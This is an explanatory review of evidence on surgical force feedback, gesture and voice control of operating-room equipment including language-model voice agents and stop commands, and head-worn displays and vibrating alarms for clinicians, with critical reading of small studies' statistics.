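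### Does less force mean fewer complications?

The idea is plausible, since a hard enough pull will tear tissue. Ohio State University's hospital tells patients on its website to expect 43% less tissue damage than with the previous model. That figure matches the reduction in force measured in bench tests, but damage doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to force. If tissue tolerates 3 newtons without injury, reducing the force from 3 newtons to 2 doesn't prevent any injury.

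Animal studies differ on how much force causes injury. Kneuertz and colleagues cite an experiment in dogs in which grips above 2 newtons damaged the lung and liver more than other organs. *An in vivo analysis of safe laparoscopic grasping thresholds for colorectal surgery* also linked grip to changes in one pig's colon. But in *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?*, researchers clamped another pig's bowel at maximum force for five minutes and found only reversible inflammation.

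The threshold from the dog experiment also doesn't apply to the da Vinci 5. Kneuertz and colleagues note that medium and high settings kept typical forces below 2 newtons, but the dogs' injuries came from gripping, and the da Vinci 5 doesn't measure grip force. The same force can also do more harm through a narrow instrument than through a wide one, because it presses on a smaller area.

Average force also predicts accidents poorly, because a surgeon can pull gently for two hours and then tear a vessel in half a second. Pulling too weakly has its own risks, such as a loose stitch or a poor view of the tissue being cut. Many complications have little to do with force, including infections and burns from instruments that seal tissue with heat.

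Robotic surgery also had good results before robots had force feedback. Intuitive's *New meta-analysis shows statistically significant improvements in patient outcomes* (2026) reports shorter hospital stays with da Vinci surgery than with keyhole or open surgery for 13 benign conditions. Most of those operations probably took place without force feedback, so any further benefit from it may be small and hard to detect. If 5% of patients have a certain complication and feedback halves the risk, a trial would need about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than any of the clinical studies had.

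The evidence for the Saroa surgical robot has the same gap. Six doctors moving grains of puffed rice gripped with an average of 0.63 newtons with touch feedback and 2.14 without it. Four of them also gripped pig lung more gently with feedback. *Initial experience of a novel surgical assist robot "Saroa"* found lower grip force during prostate surgery. Oshima, Yoshiki and colleagues (2025) report five operations without complications in *Initial Experience with the Saroa Surgical System in Robot-Assisted Hysterectomy*, but they had no comparison group and recorded no forces.

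### Training with feedback, operating without it

Beginners seem to gain most from touch, but many will go on to use robots that lack it. Gomez and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts. Twelve trainee surgeons each did five simulated stomach operations, and half felt the instruments' vibrations during the first four. They then operated on patients without vibration feedback.

Across 76 real operations, the trainees who had practised with vibration rated their workload lower (0.46 against 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1). The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and it was absent in the first three operations, when any effect of the simulation should have been strongest. Twelve people are also too few to rule out a chance difference between the groups. The trainees did not find operating harder without the vibration, which is mildly reassuring about whether they had come to depend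 on it. The study did not test whether they operated more safely.

### How the feedback can mislead

A badly calibrated sensor gives the surgeon false confidence. If it reads 30% low, a 3-newton pull feels like 2.1 newtons. Repeated sterilisation can make a sensor drift like this. Even a working system can be imprecise: Ueda and colleagues put the error in Saroa's grip estimates at less than 20% of its maximum force. If that maximum is the 6-newton limit they describe, the error could approach 1.2 newtons, almost twice the average grip in the rice test.

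The da Vinci 5 relays only the force at the instrument's tip. If the shaft presses against an organ outside the camera's view, the surgeon may feel nothing. Most chest operations used only one type of force-sensing instrument, so a surgeon could have feedback in one hand and none in the other. Users generally can't feel forces below about 0.5 newtons, which matters in very delicate work.

The feedback settings create a risk of mode confusion. When the controller offers no resistance, the instrument may be barely touching the tissue, or the feedback may be off. The same pull also feels lighter on the low setting than on high, so a surgeon who moves between robots or takes over from a colleague has to know the setting to judge how hard the instrument is pulling.

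Stronger feedback isn't always practical either. Nishi and colleagues avoided the high setting because it felt excessive and could interfere with smooth pulling. The surgeon in the prostate series usually chose the low setting. Surgeons using Saroa reported mild fatigue in their fingers and forearms during long operations with strong feedback. The advertised 43% depends on a setting that many surgeons may not choose.

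Surgeons who come to rely on touch feedback may also watch the tissue less closely. If the feedback then failed, they could keep pulling harder because they felt no resistance. None of the da Vinci 5 studies tested a sudden failure. Researchers could do so safely in a simulator by cutting the feedback without warning and measuring how much force surgeons apply before they notice.

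## Can surgeons safely control equipment by gesture and voice?

Surgeons can probably use gestures and speech safely to view scans and adjust lamps, where a mistake is usually easy to see and undo. Nobody has shown that recognition is reliable enough to move a robot arm inside a patient. Most of the studies are small and took place outside real operations. They also tend to count how many commands the system recognised, but not how often it acted without one. AI interprets the person's input in all of these systems, and it also controls the movement of the two robots described below.

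### Hands that can't touch a mouse

A surgeon in sterile gloves can't use an ordinary mouse, keyboard or touchscreen without contaminating them. In *GestureClean*, Wachs, Rodgers and colleagues describe the two usual workarounds. The surgeon can tell an assistant at the computer what to show, which leads to misunderstandings. Or the surgeon can stop operating, find the image, and then scrub and put on gloves again.

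Adjusting the lamps causes a similar interruption, even though staff can move them by hand. Researchers observed an 81-minute open liver operation for *Using Gesture and Speech to Control Surgical Lighting Systems* (Zargham, 2025). The team adjusted the lamps 21 times, about once every four minutes. The lead surgeon made only a fifth of these adjustments, but had to stop working to make them.

Whether touchless control saves time depends on the alternative. Wachs and colleagues cite one experiment in which gestures were significantly more efficient than instructing an assistant aloud, and another in which touchless control took significantly longer than a keyboard and mouse. The first comparison is closer to the choice a surgeon in sterile gloves faces.

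### How the system decides that it has heard or seen a command

In the system that Wachs and colleagues built, a depth camera films the surgeon and software locates the joints of the body and hands. A classifier then estimates the probability of each known gesture. A voice system usually transcribes the speech and matches it to a command, or passes it to a language model. Both kinds of system must first solve the harder problem of detecting which movements or speech are meant as commands, because surgeons move their hands and talk to colleagues throughout an operation, and nearly all of this is unrelated to the equipment.

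Designers have several ways to separate commands from everything else:

- **A wake word.** Zargham's lamp responds to speech only after "Hey, light!". In an early version of the design, the user then had five seconds to give a command.
- **A held pose.** The same lamp ignores a gesture until the user has held it for 1.5 seconds, and then plays a sound.
- **An unlikely movement.** Steinke, Muehlenbrock and colleagues, in *Effects of Visual, Auditory, and Haptic Feedback on Gesture Interaction*, used a double pinch of thumb and index finger within 1.35 seconds, because people rarely do this by accident.
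- **Context.** Alvarez-Lopez, Maina and Saigí-Rubió, in *Use of Commercial Off-The-Shelf Devices for the Detection of Manual Gestures*, list an experiment in which cues such as the user's focus of attention cut false positives from 20.76% to 2.33%.
- **Identity.** Several people's hands may be near the wound, so Zargham's camera followed only hands in blue gloves. Blood on the gloves could defeat this.

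Most of these also make a command slower or harder to give.

### What a review of 86 studies found

Alvarez-Lopez and colleagues reviewed 86 studies, published from 2000 to 2017, that used cheap consumer sensors, mainly Microsoft's Kinect and the Leap Motion. About half of the studies dealt with viewing medical images. Most were proofs of concept or early user tests, and only two were randomised controlled trials. In 29% of the papers, the researchers did not say what they had measured.

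The results for recognition were mostly encouraging. In one study, ten radiology residents used speech and gestures during angiographies and needle procedures, and the system recognised 93% of commands, with fewer errors for speech than for gestures. In another, ten doctors took 1.4 times as long to recreate an image with gestures as with a mouse and keyboard, and the voice recognition did not work properly.

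Alvarez-Lopez and colleagues also report positive acceptance in 85% of the Kinect studies, but a surgeon who tries a prototype for half an hour can't judge how it will work over hundreds of operations. The hardware has also changed, since Microsoft took the Kinect off the market in October 2017.

### The Purdue project

In a 2016–2019 project funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Wachs and colleagues recorded nine neurosurgeons using image-viewing software. They drew up a list of 34 commands and asked each surgeon to invent a gesture for each command.

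The surgeons often disagreed about which gestures to use. By the researchers' measure, an average of 58% agreed on a gesture for the simple part of a command, such as "up" or "in", and about 34% agreed on one for the more abstract part, such as changing the screen layout. Surgeons apparently share no natural set of gestures for scans that a designer could adopt, so most would have to learn someone else's.

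Seven neurosurgeons and five nurse practitioners then tried the system. It recognised 80% to 95% of gestures, depending on the set. Wachs and colleagues considered this too low for real use, because people would get frustrated at having to repeat themselves. They added a confirmation step. The screen showed the system's five best guesses, and the user chose one with a dance pad or opened a list of all the commands. The scan did not change until the user accepted a command.

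Eleven of the 12 agreed that the system could do what the task required, and ten found it easy to work with. But six said it made the procedure longer. The study's measure of speed left out the time spent on the dance pad, so it doesn't show how much time confirmation adds. Surgeons may also need their feet for other pedals.

### Talking to a lamp, and feeling a gesture register

Eleven surgeons or assistant surgeons and one medical student tested Zargham's lamp in a mock operating room, following interviews, focus groups and a virtual-reality trial. They could control all its functions by speech or by gesture. To move the beam, for example, they made an "OK" sign, and the light followed their thumb until they opened their hand.

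Nine of the 12 could imagine using such a system regularly. They preferred speech for switching the light on or recalling a saved position, and gestures for moving the beam. Five said speech was unsuitable for positioning because a command such as "20 centimeters left" requires the surgeon to estimate a distance.

The researchers saw recognition errors with both speech and gestures, but Zargham gives no error rates, so we don't know how often the lamp would respond incorrectly. The study also took place without a patient or the noise of an operation. In the earlier virtual-reality trial, one of the six surgeons had trouble with the speech commands because of an accent and used only gestures in the final round. Two surgeons thought the errors and delays could be dangerous in an emergency such as heavy bleeding.

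Steinke and colleagues studied how people can tell whether a gesture has registered. The participants, 25 non-surgeons and a group of eight surgeons and two final-year trainees, sorted Lego bricks with tweezers while loudspeakers played operating-room noise at 70 decibels. Every 20 or 25 seconds, they had to use a double pinch to answer a colour-and-word puzzle on a projected display. The display highlighted the selected answer, and in some rounds a sound, a vibrating wristband or both also confirmed it. By design, the system ignored some pinches, so participants had to notice and try again.

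The non-surgeons reported significantly less workload with any kind of feedback than with none. Neither group's workload or brick count differed significantly between the kinds of feedback. Some participants said that a sound or vibration let them return to the bricks without checking the display, and many found vibration clearer because room noise can't mask it. The surgeons more often found all three signals together intrusive. With only ten surgeons, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

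The experiment tested only missed commands. Vibration might help more after a false activation, because a surgeon who feels a buzz without having pinched knows at once that the system has acted.

### Seven unwanted actions in two hours

A low false-activation rate can still produce many unwanted actions, because the system has so many chances to be wrong. Suppose that it checks for a command once a second during a two-hour operation:

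1. Two hours contain 7,200 checks.
2. If the system wrongly detects a command in 0.1% of them, it acts about 7 times when nobody asked.
3. If the surgeon gives 40 real commands and the system recognises 95%, it acts correctly 38 times.
4. The equipment therefore acts about 45 times in total, and nobody commanded 7 of those actions, or about one in six.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this system as 95% accurate with a false-activation rate of 0.1%.

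A wake word reduces the number of checks. If the system listens for only five seconds after each wake word, 40 commands add up to 200 seconds of listening. At the same 0.1% rate, that gives 0.2 unwanted actions per operation instead of 7. This assumes that the wake-word detector almost never responds to ordinary conversation. Real errors would also come in clusters. A hand holding a retractor in a gesture-like position might trigger the same command repeatedly, and requiring a held pose would not prevent that.

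Seven unwanted actions by a lamp are mostly a nuisance because the surgeon sees the light move and moves it back, although an unwanted movement could be dangerous during heavy bleeding. A single unwanted movement by a robot arm with an instrument inside the patient could tear a vessel. Limiting such movements to one in 1,000 two-hour operations would require a false-activation rate of about one in 7 million checks.

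Proving that a system was this good would also take a long time. When a test produces no errors, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible error rate at about three divided by the length of the test. Showing fewer than one unwanted movement per 1,000 operations would therefore take about 6,000 hours of testing with no unwanted movements.

### Language models in the operating room

Older voice systems required surgeons to memorise fixed phrases. In *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested VISA, which accepts ordinary speech. It displays patient records, CT scans or a three-dimensional model of the anatomy over the surgical video, but doesn't move the instruments.

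VISA waits for the word "davinci" and then records until there have been four seconds of silence. Speech-recognition software transcribes the command, and a language model corrects likely mistakes and checks whether the request is valid. Further calls to the model select the type of data and the exact action.

VISA got every step right, including the transcription, for only 65.8% of the 240 commands tested. But the language model corrected many of the errors, for example by changing "city" back to "CT", so VISA produced the right result at the first attempt for 89.2% of the commands. When the speaker could restate a command that VISA had rejected, the success rate rose to 95.8%.

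These figures don't include the wake word, which VISA missed in 34 of 300 attempts, sometimes because it recognised the word as "David". If the two kinds of error are independent, a surgeon's first attempt would succeed about 79% of the time, and about eight of 40 commands would need repeating, which is tiresome but tolerable for a scan. The delay also rules out using VISA for anything urgent, because it took an average of two seconds to recognise the wake word and also needs the four seconds of silence before it starts to interpret the command.

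Park and colleagues also tested for false activations by speaking 15 phrases unrelated to VISA, such as "Apply suction", over one hour. VISA never activated. By the rule above, this result is still compatible with up to three false activations an hour.

When the wake word came before the same 15 phrases, VISA wrongly accepted three as valid commands. One was a question about whether the patient's vital signs were stable, which VISA has no data on. In such cases it either hid the display or showed the information from earlier, which a surgeon could mistake for an answer. The model's ability to guess the meaning of garbled commands is useful, but it can also lead the model to treat a request it can't fulfil as a valid command.

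*A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (Zhou, 2026) describes a more ambitious design from United Imaging Surgical. It is meant to control many devices, including lamps, cameras, operating tables and the electrosurgical units that cut and seal tissue with electric current. After the wake word, a language model classifies each utterance as chatter or a medical command, using the last five exchanges as context.

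Parts of the design limit the damage a misunderstanding could do. The software keeps settings such as brightness within fixed limits, whatever the model requests. It also hides functions that don't suit the user's role, the connected devices or the stage of the operation. However, Zhou's permission rules let any role control devices. To cut the delay by about 30%, the system starts carrying out tasks before the model has finished writing its output. That is sensible for a lamp, but for an electrosurgical unit it leaves less time for someone to notice a mistake.

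### When the instruction itself is unclear

A system can transcribe every word correctly and still fail to identify what the surgeon wants. For example, "Adjust the position slightly and proceed" doesn't specify which instrument to move, how far to move it, or what to do next. A human assistant can often work this out by following the operation, or can ask the surgeon.

Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, also tried to make a robot ask about unclear instructions. A language model scores each instruction for ambiguity from 0 to 10 in five ways, for example by looking for vague words, missing steps or risks to the patient. The system compares the average score and the spread of the five scores with the same figures for instructions that people have already labelled. It then classifies the new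 instruction as ambiguous, clear or uncertain, and can ask for clarification unless the instruction is clear.

The better of two models classified 33 of 40 test instructions correctly, catching 17 of the 20 ambiguous ones but misclassifying four of the 20 clear ones as ambiguous. If a surgeon gave 100 instructions, ten of them ambiguous, the robot would at these rates catch eight or nine of the ten but also query about 18 clear ones. About two-thirds of its questions would be unnecessary, and the surgeon might soon start to ignore them.

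The model did worst on the most important type of ambiguous instruction, the type that could endanger the patient, catching only three of five. Five examples are too few to measure this well, and the paper's figures are inconsistent, since the ambiguous instructions the model caught add up to 16 across the four types instead of 17. Davila and colleagues also don't make clear whether the 40 test instructions were different from the 40 they used to calibrate the system. If they were the same, the results are probably too favourable.

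### Robots that take spoken instructions

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues published results for SRT-H, a surgical robot that learned from recorded demonstrations. One AI model uses camera images to generate short instructions in plain language, and a second model turns them into movements. A person can override the first model's instruction by speaking a correction, such as telling the robot to move one arm to the left.

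The autonomous surgical system SRT-H performed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body, and succeeded each time without human intervention. However, eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, and the organs did not bleed or move with breathing. Because nobody had to intervene, the runs don't show how reliably a spoken correction would prevent an injury. The surgeon would have to notice the error, decide what to say and finish saying it before the instrument reached the tissue.

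A wheelchair-mounted arm that hands people everyday objects deals with this problem more directly. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, keep the command to stop separate from all the others. Ordinary requests follow a long route:

1. A detector on the device hears the wake phrase and opens a connection to a language model in the cloud.
2. The model turns the request into a form with fixed fields, such as the object and its destination.
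3. Ordinary rule-based software checks the form. It asks for clarification if something is missing, and rejects the request if the arm isn't trained for the task, can't see the object or would exceed its limits on speed and reach.
4. A second AI model moves the arm, using only an instruction on which it was trained.

A separate detector on the device listens continuously for "stop" and "pause" and sends these commands straight to the arm's controller, so they work even if the network is down or the language model has misunderstood everything so far.

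The arm stopped in all 20 tests, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds after the end of the word. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel about 2 centimetres in that time, plus the distance it covered while the person was speaking. The system also correctly handled 55 of 60 spoken requests, a set that included vague requests and remarks meant for someone else, and completed 16 of 20 deliveries.

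One of the researchers spoke all 60 requests, and the tests involved lab members instead of wheelchair users. Twenty successful stops are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, which is far too high for an emergency stop.

### Matching the safeguard to the harm

The table sorts typical commands by the harm an error could do and whether the surgeon could undo it. The safeguards are inferences from the evidence above and don't come from any standard.

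| Command | Result of an error | Can the surgeon undo it? | Reasonable safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show another scan | Wrong picture | Yes, if they notice | Label the image clearly |
| Move or dim a lamp | Poor view | Yes, within seconds | Wake word or held gesture, with a manual handle as backup |
| Change an electrosurgical setting | Possible burn | The setting, but not the burn | Confirmation before the change |
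| Move an instrument near tissue | Possible tear | Often not | Confirmation, limits on speed and reach, separate stop |
| Clip or cut | Permanent injury | No | Direct control by the surgeon, or confirmation of each step |

Even showing the wrong scan can be serious if nobody notices. A surgeon who asks for a scan of the left lung and sees an unlabeled scan of the right lung could plan a cut from it.

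Confirmation works well against false activations, because the system would have to make two separate mistakes before anything happened. But it takes time, as the Purdue users found, and people who have to confirm every small change may start doing so automatically, so it makes sense to save it for actions that are hard to reverse. The confirmation should also go through a different channel, such as a pedal, because noise that makes the system misrecognize a spoken command could also make it misrecognize "yes".

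A limited command set also reduces the harm from misheard speech, because software with no function for moving an instrument cannot move one in response to a misheard sentence. An update to Lynk & Co cars followed the same reasoning and stopped drivers from switching off the headlights by voice while moving. A limited set is less flexible, so a surgeon with an unusual request has to ask a colleague instead.

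Designers should set a low threshold for the stop command, unlike all the others, and accept more false stops, because an unnecessary stop usually causes a delay of a few seconds, while a missed one could cause an injury. VoiceGuard's stop doesn't use the network or the language model, but it still depends on a microphone and on the person being able to speak. A surgical robot should therefore also have a physical stop that bypasses the recognition software. The da Vinci already has a similar safeguard, a sensor that disconnects the instruments when the surgeon's head leaves the viewer.

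Designers also have to decide what "stop" means for each device. An arm moving towards tissue should freeze, but one clamping a bleeding vessel must not let go.

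## Do head-worn displays and vibrating alarms help clinicians notice more?

Head-worn displays and vibrating alarms help most when a clinician can't easily see or hear the patient monitor. In one hospital study, anaesthetists supervising six operating rooms noticed 67% of alarms while wearing a display and 7% without it. When the monitor is nearby, the benefit is smaller and less consistent, and images laid over the operating field can make surgeons miss things that are plainly visible. Most of these devices need no AI, because they only pass on a monitor's readings or a scan. The exception is an experiment in which AI predicts from the wearer's eye movements whether they will notice an emergency.

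### Eyes on the patient or on the monitor

During an operation, an anaesthetist watches the patient's skin colour and breathing, and reads the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a screen. *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2021) notes that the screen is sometimes outside the anaesthetist's line of sight, so checking it means turning away from the patient.

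The monitor also sounds an alarm when a reading looks abnormal. Andrade and colleagues cite up to 700 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, counting all the devices at the bedside, or about one every two minutes. Many alarms are false or need no action, and staff who hear them all day may develop alarm fatigue, where they respond late or not at all, even to real alarms.

A head-worn display addresses the first problem by putting the readings in front of the eye. Vibration could help with both, since a clinician can feel it without looking up and nobody else has to hear it. It also fits multiple resource theory, which holds that tasks interfere less when they use different senses.

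### Missing what is in plain view

Clinicians who have information displayed in their line of sight may still miss other things there. Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In one experiment, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty missed it, and more than half of those had looked straight at it.

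An overlay can make this worse because it is conspicuous and useful, so it tends to hold attention. *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 32 surgeons and trainees, who steered an endoscope (a thin camera) to a target in a cadaver. Seventeen saw only the camera picture, and the other 15 also saw outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves drawn over it. The researchers hadn't mentioned two things near the target: a screw, and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus.

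Twelve of the 17 people with the ordinary picture noticed at least one of the two, compared with one of the 15 with the overlay. The overlay did help with the task, cutting the median distance from the target from 4.1 to 2.1 millimetres.

Even without the overlay, people missed a lot. Only four of the 32 said they had noticed anything unusual before the researchers asked about particular findings. Leading questions may have prompted a few people to say yes, but both groups got the same questions, so this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

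### The overlay or the workload

Later experiments were less consistent. The table shows how many people noticed each unexpected item, starting with the 2013 experiment.

| Task | Unexpected item | No guidance | Guidance on a separate screen | Overlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering an endoscope (2013) | Screw | 7 of 17 | – | 1 of 15 |
| | Displaced optic nerve | 7 of 17 | – | 0 of 15 |
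| Steering an endoscope (2014) | Screw | – | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| | Displaced optic nerve | – | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Finding an aneurysm in a model head (2015) | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Watching a video of surgery (2015) | Swab at the edge | 7 of 24 | – | 12 of 49 |
| | Suture in the centre | 22 of 24 | – | 44 of 49 |

In the aneurysm experiment, guidance on a separate screen reduced noticing almost as much as an overlay did, so following any guide may narrow attention, wherever it appears. But the participants were students and junior doctors with no experience of endoscopy, and with only ten people in each group, two or three of them could have changed the results.

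In the video experiment, the overlay made no significant difference to what participants noticed, but mental load did. The 73 surgeons and trainees watched a recording of a robotic kidney operation. Of those who had to count the instruments' movements, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who only watched. About 90% of both groups noticed the suture. The researchers argued that people using overlays in earlier experiments had missed more because managing the tracking equipment added to their mental load.

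That may be part of the answer, but watching a video is a weak test of an overlay. The viewers didn't need the overlay, so they could ignore it, whereas a surgeon who steers by one has to keep attending to it. The results are compatible if an overlay does the most harm when the surgeon depends on it, which is also when it is most useful.

In 2024, psychologists reviewed 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine and concluded that most don't clearly demonstrate it. Several of the experiments included two unexpected items, and someone who has spotted one may start looking for more. The cause of a miss affects how to prevent it. Tests of attention and memory predict how well people divide their attention, but hardly predict who will notice something unexpected. Hospitals therefore probably can't prevent misses of unexpected things by choosing more attentive staff, though a second person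 with a different task might catch some of what the first one misses.

### Newer headsets

The 2013 overlay consisted of outlines on an ordinary monitor, whereas headsets can now place a three-dimensional model over the patient's body. The trouble seems to come from covering the tissue the surgeon is working on, and most experimental navigation headsets also do this, according to Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Is Overlain Display a Right Choice for AR Navigation?*. Headsets also add a new problem. *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery* (Zachmann, Haddawy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a semi-transparent model can seem to float above the patient instead of lying inside the body.

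Zachmann and colleagues describe the use of headsets during operations as still at an early stage. *First use of augmented reality headset in minimally invasive general surgery* (Broderick, Spurzem and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of operations, beginning in August 2024, in which surgeons wore an Apple Vision Pro. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt-Developed Mixed Reality Platform Performs on Par with Standard Screens* (2026) reports that surgeons operating on cadavers did about as well viewing the camera picture in a headset as on a monitor.

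Merging pictures can also reduce how often surgeons look back and forth. In *Visual marker-based augmented reality for intraoperative ultrasound in minimally invasive surgery*, surgeons located tumours and blood vessels with ultrasound. An overlay cut their gaze shifts between two monitors from 8.4 to 1.8 per target but didn't save time. None of these results shows whether a surgeon using the display would notice a forgotten swab.

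*Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. Thirty people, with an average age of 23.5 and mostly without medical certification, gave chest compressions to a mannequin while a Magic Leap 2 headset showed them how deep and fast they were pressing. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. Participants showed poor awareness in 24 of the 60 incidents. They failed to perceive 19 of these properly, and noticed the other five but misunderstood them or responded unreasonably.

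Participants who showed good awareness had spent about 19 percentage points less of their time looking at the virtual graphics beforehand. That fits the idea that the graphics absorb attention, but nobody did the task without a headset, and chest compressions also absorb attention. Participants also knew to watch for unusual events, so this wasn't a strict test of inattentional blindness. They did better in later trials.

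Qu and colleagues then trained an AI model to predict poor awareness from seven seconds of eye movements. It was right 83% of the time for people who weren't in its training data, compared with about 60% for always predicting good awareness. Such a model could prompt a wearer to look around, but with one in six predictions wrong, it would also give many unnecessary prompts.

Headsets may help clinicians remember steps more than they help them notice surprises. In *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* (2025), Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues tested 24 teams in simulated crises such as cardiac arrest. Teams missed 15.1% of critical steps with a checklist in a headset, 18.3% with a paper checklist and 29.8% with none. (The abstract gives 8.32% for paper, apparently a misprint.) Most of the benefit came from having a checklist at all, and the difference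 between headset and paper was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The anaesthetists' heart rhythms also suggested that the headset increased their mental load.

### Vital signs in front of the eye

A simpler kind of head-worn display shows only the patient's vital signs, usually in front of one eye. *The Use of Head-Worn Displays for Vital Sign Monitoring* (Elrose, Hill and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 studies of these displays, each typically with about a dozen participants.

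The 67% figure comes from one of them. The anaesthetists worked for three hours with the display and three hours without it. The display showed alarms from all six rooms and sounded them through the headset. The anaesthetists noticed far more alarms with the display, but they did not notice them any faster. Elrose and colleagues report six anaesthetists and Andrade and colleagues report eight, both very small samples.

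A supervisor in one room may not be able to hear an alarm in another, so the 7% doesn't mean that the anaesthetists were careless. The display probably helped mainly by relaying alarms to someone out of earshot, and a wristband or phone might have done that too. Half the participants found the display too big or heavy, and the alarms distracted them during work that needed concentration.

Head-worn displays helped less when the monitor was in the same room. In two simulator experiments, with 12 and 16 anaesthetists, those wearing a display did not notice more unexpected changes in the patient's condition than those using the ordinary monitor. The first experiment also included events in the room, such as the patient's eyes opening under anaesthesia or a medical student fainting. Wearers noticed these neither faster nor slower, which is mildly reassuring about the risk of inattentional blindness.

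The same researchers then made the monitor harder to use by placing it behind the anaesthetists, who were also busy with their hands. This time the head-worn display helped the anaesthetists notice changes shown as numbers, but they did worse with a change shown as a moving trace. A small display in front of the eye may be a poor place for a detailed graph.

In two of three simulations that measured reactions to abnormal vital signs during procedures, participants responded faster with a head-worn display. In one of these, the average response time fell from 51.5 to 35.5 seconds, but everyone did the test without the display first, so practice could account for some of the gain.

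All seven studies that examined where clinicians looked found a change, usually towards facing the patient for longer. But as Elrose and colleagues point out, someone facing the patient may be reading the numbers on the display rather than watching the patient. Seven studies took place in real hospitals, and none measured deaths, injuries or complications. The more recent review *Current Clinical and Educational Uses of Immersive Reality in Anesthesia* also describes conflicting results on whether head-worn displays help anaesthetists notice events.

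### How a buzz or a sound can describe a patient

An ordinary alarm mostly indicates that something is wrong and how urgent it is. Researchers have tried to make signals carry more information, so that clinicians can learn what has changed without looking at the monitor.

| Signal | What carries the information | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vibration | Position | Each motor on a belt stands for one vital sign |
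| Vibration | Order | The buzz travels up the arm when a value rises and down when it falls |
| Vibration | Strength | A stronger buzz means a bigger change |
| Auditory icon | A sound with an obvious meaning | A heartbeat for a heart problem |
| Continuous sonification | A sound that follows a value all the time | A pulse tone that drops in pitch as blood oxygen falls |

Continuous sonification lets an anaesthetist hear a gradual change before it is large enough to set off an alarm. In the simulator experiment with 16 anaesthetists, adding sounds that tracked breathing and blood pressure significantly increased the number of events they noticed, but the head-worn display alone did not.

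Vibration can also be continuous. Sixteen anaesthetists took an average of 56 seconds to detect an event with the monitor alone, 28 seconds with vibrating alarms, 27 with continuous vibration and 14 with a combination of the two. But they thought the monitor and the simple vibrating alarms were better for multitasking, and found the continuous versions uncomfortable.

Clinicians also have to be able to read a code easily while they work. In a laboratory, anaesthetists wearing a belt with 16 possible signals missed 2% of them when they had little else to do and 17% when they were busy. In real operations on children, 17 anaesthetists noticed 81% of 530 signals from the same belt and identified 89.5% correctly. If the 89.5% refers only to the signals they noticed, they correctly identified about 72% of the total. At that rate, the belt is useful as a supplement to the monitor but not reliable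 enough to replace it.

### Testing the new alarms

Sound and vibration together can be easier to interpret than sound alone. In *SAVIOR ICU* (2020), drums stood for heart rate, a piano for blood pressure and a guitar for blood oxygen. Matching vibrations accompanied the music in half of the trials, and in those trials participants were better at identifying which vital sign had changed and when.

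But Rios, Katzman and colleagues (2023), in *Multisensory alarm to benefit alarm identification and decrease workload*, found that 19 undergraduates doing a demanding task responded fastest to a conventional alarm. Adding vibration made no significant difference to how accurately they identified the type of alarm, its priority or the patient. They reported the lowest workload with a version that used vibration for only part of the message. Responses to the vibrating alarms were probably slower because a vibration pattern takes time to play. The patterns in the studies that Andrade and colleagues reviewed lasted 0.5 to 3.5 seconds.

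When researchers added vibration to a smartwatch that already used pictures and sound, 30 people responded 0.23 seconds sooner, about the same gain that vibration brings drivers. This hardly matters on a ward, where a nurse may need much longer than that to reach the patient.

The other experiment compared having a watch with not having one. Sixteen nurses, working in groups of four, each looked after five simulated patients. Over 90 minutes, the watch cut the total time each nurse took to respond to important alarms by a median of about six minutes. The watch showed which patient had set off the alarm and how urgent it was, so the nurses didn't have to go to each monitor. They could also silence an alarm from a distance, which saves time but could let a nurse dismiss a real emergency without seeing the patient.

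Many of the people in these experiments were not clinicians. The first test of a vibrating armband used ten engineering students, and two of the studies of head-worn displays used 57 and 76 undergraduates. Experiments with students can test whether people can tell two signals apart, but not how a nurse with ten years' experience of false alarms will react to another one. A short experiment also doesn't give participants time to develop alarm fatigue.

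### Softer alarms in Zurich

Philips has redesigned the alarm sounds on its patient monitors to be less harsh. University Hospital Zurich introduced the new sounds in its operating rooms in April 2024. In *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms*, Hunn, Nöthiger and colleagues (2025) tested 77 anaesthetists and anaesthesia nurses on the old sounds before the change and on the new ones at least four months after it. Philips played no part in the study's design or analysis.

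| | Old sounds | New sounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasantness (out of 4) | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Usefulness (out of 4) | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Low-priority alarms recognised | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| Medium-priority alarms recognised | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| High-priority alarms recognised | 81.4% | 89.0% |

Staff recognised the most urgent alarms more often with the new sounds, which is the most important result for safety. The published p-value (0.002) looks too small, since the confidence interval implies about 0.015, but the gain is still significant. However, staff misjudged medium-priority alarms twice as often as before, mostly taking them for low-priority ones. They had heard the old sounds for years and the new ones for months, so some of these errors may disappear with practice. Staff also heard the test sounds from a laptop, so the results don't show how quickly they respond to a real patient's alarm.

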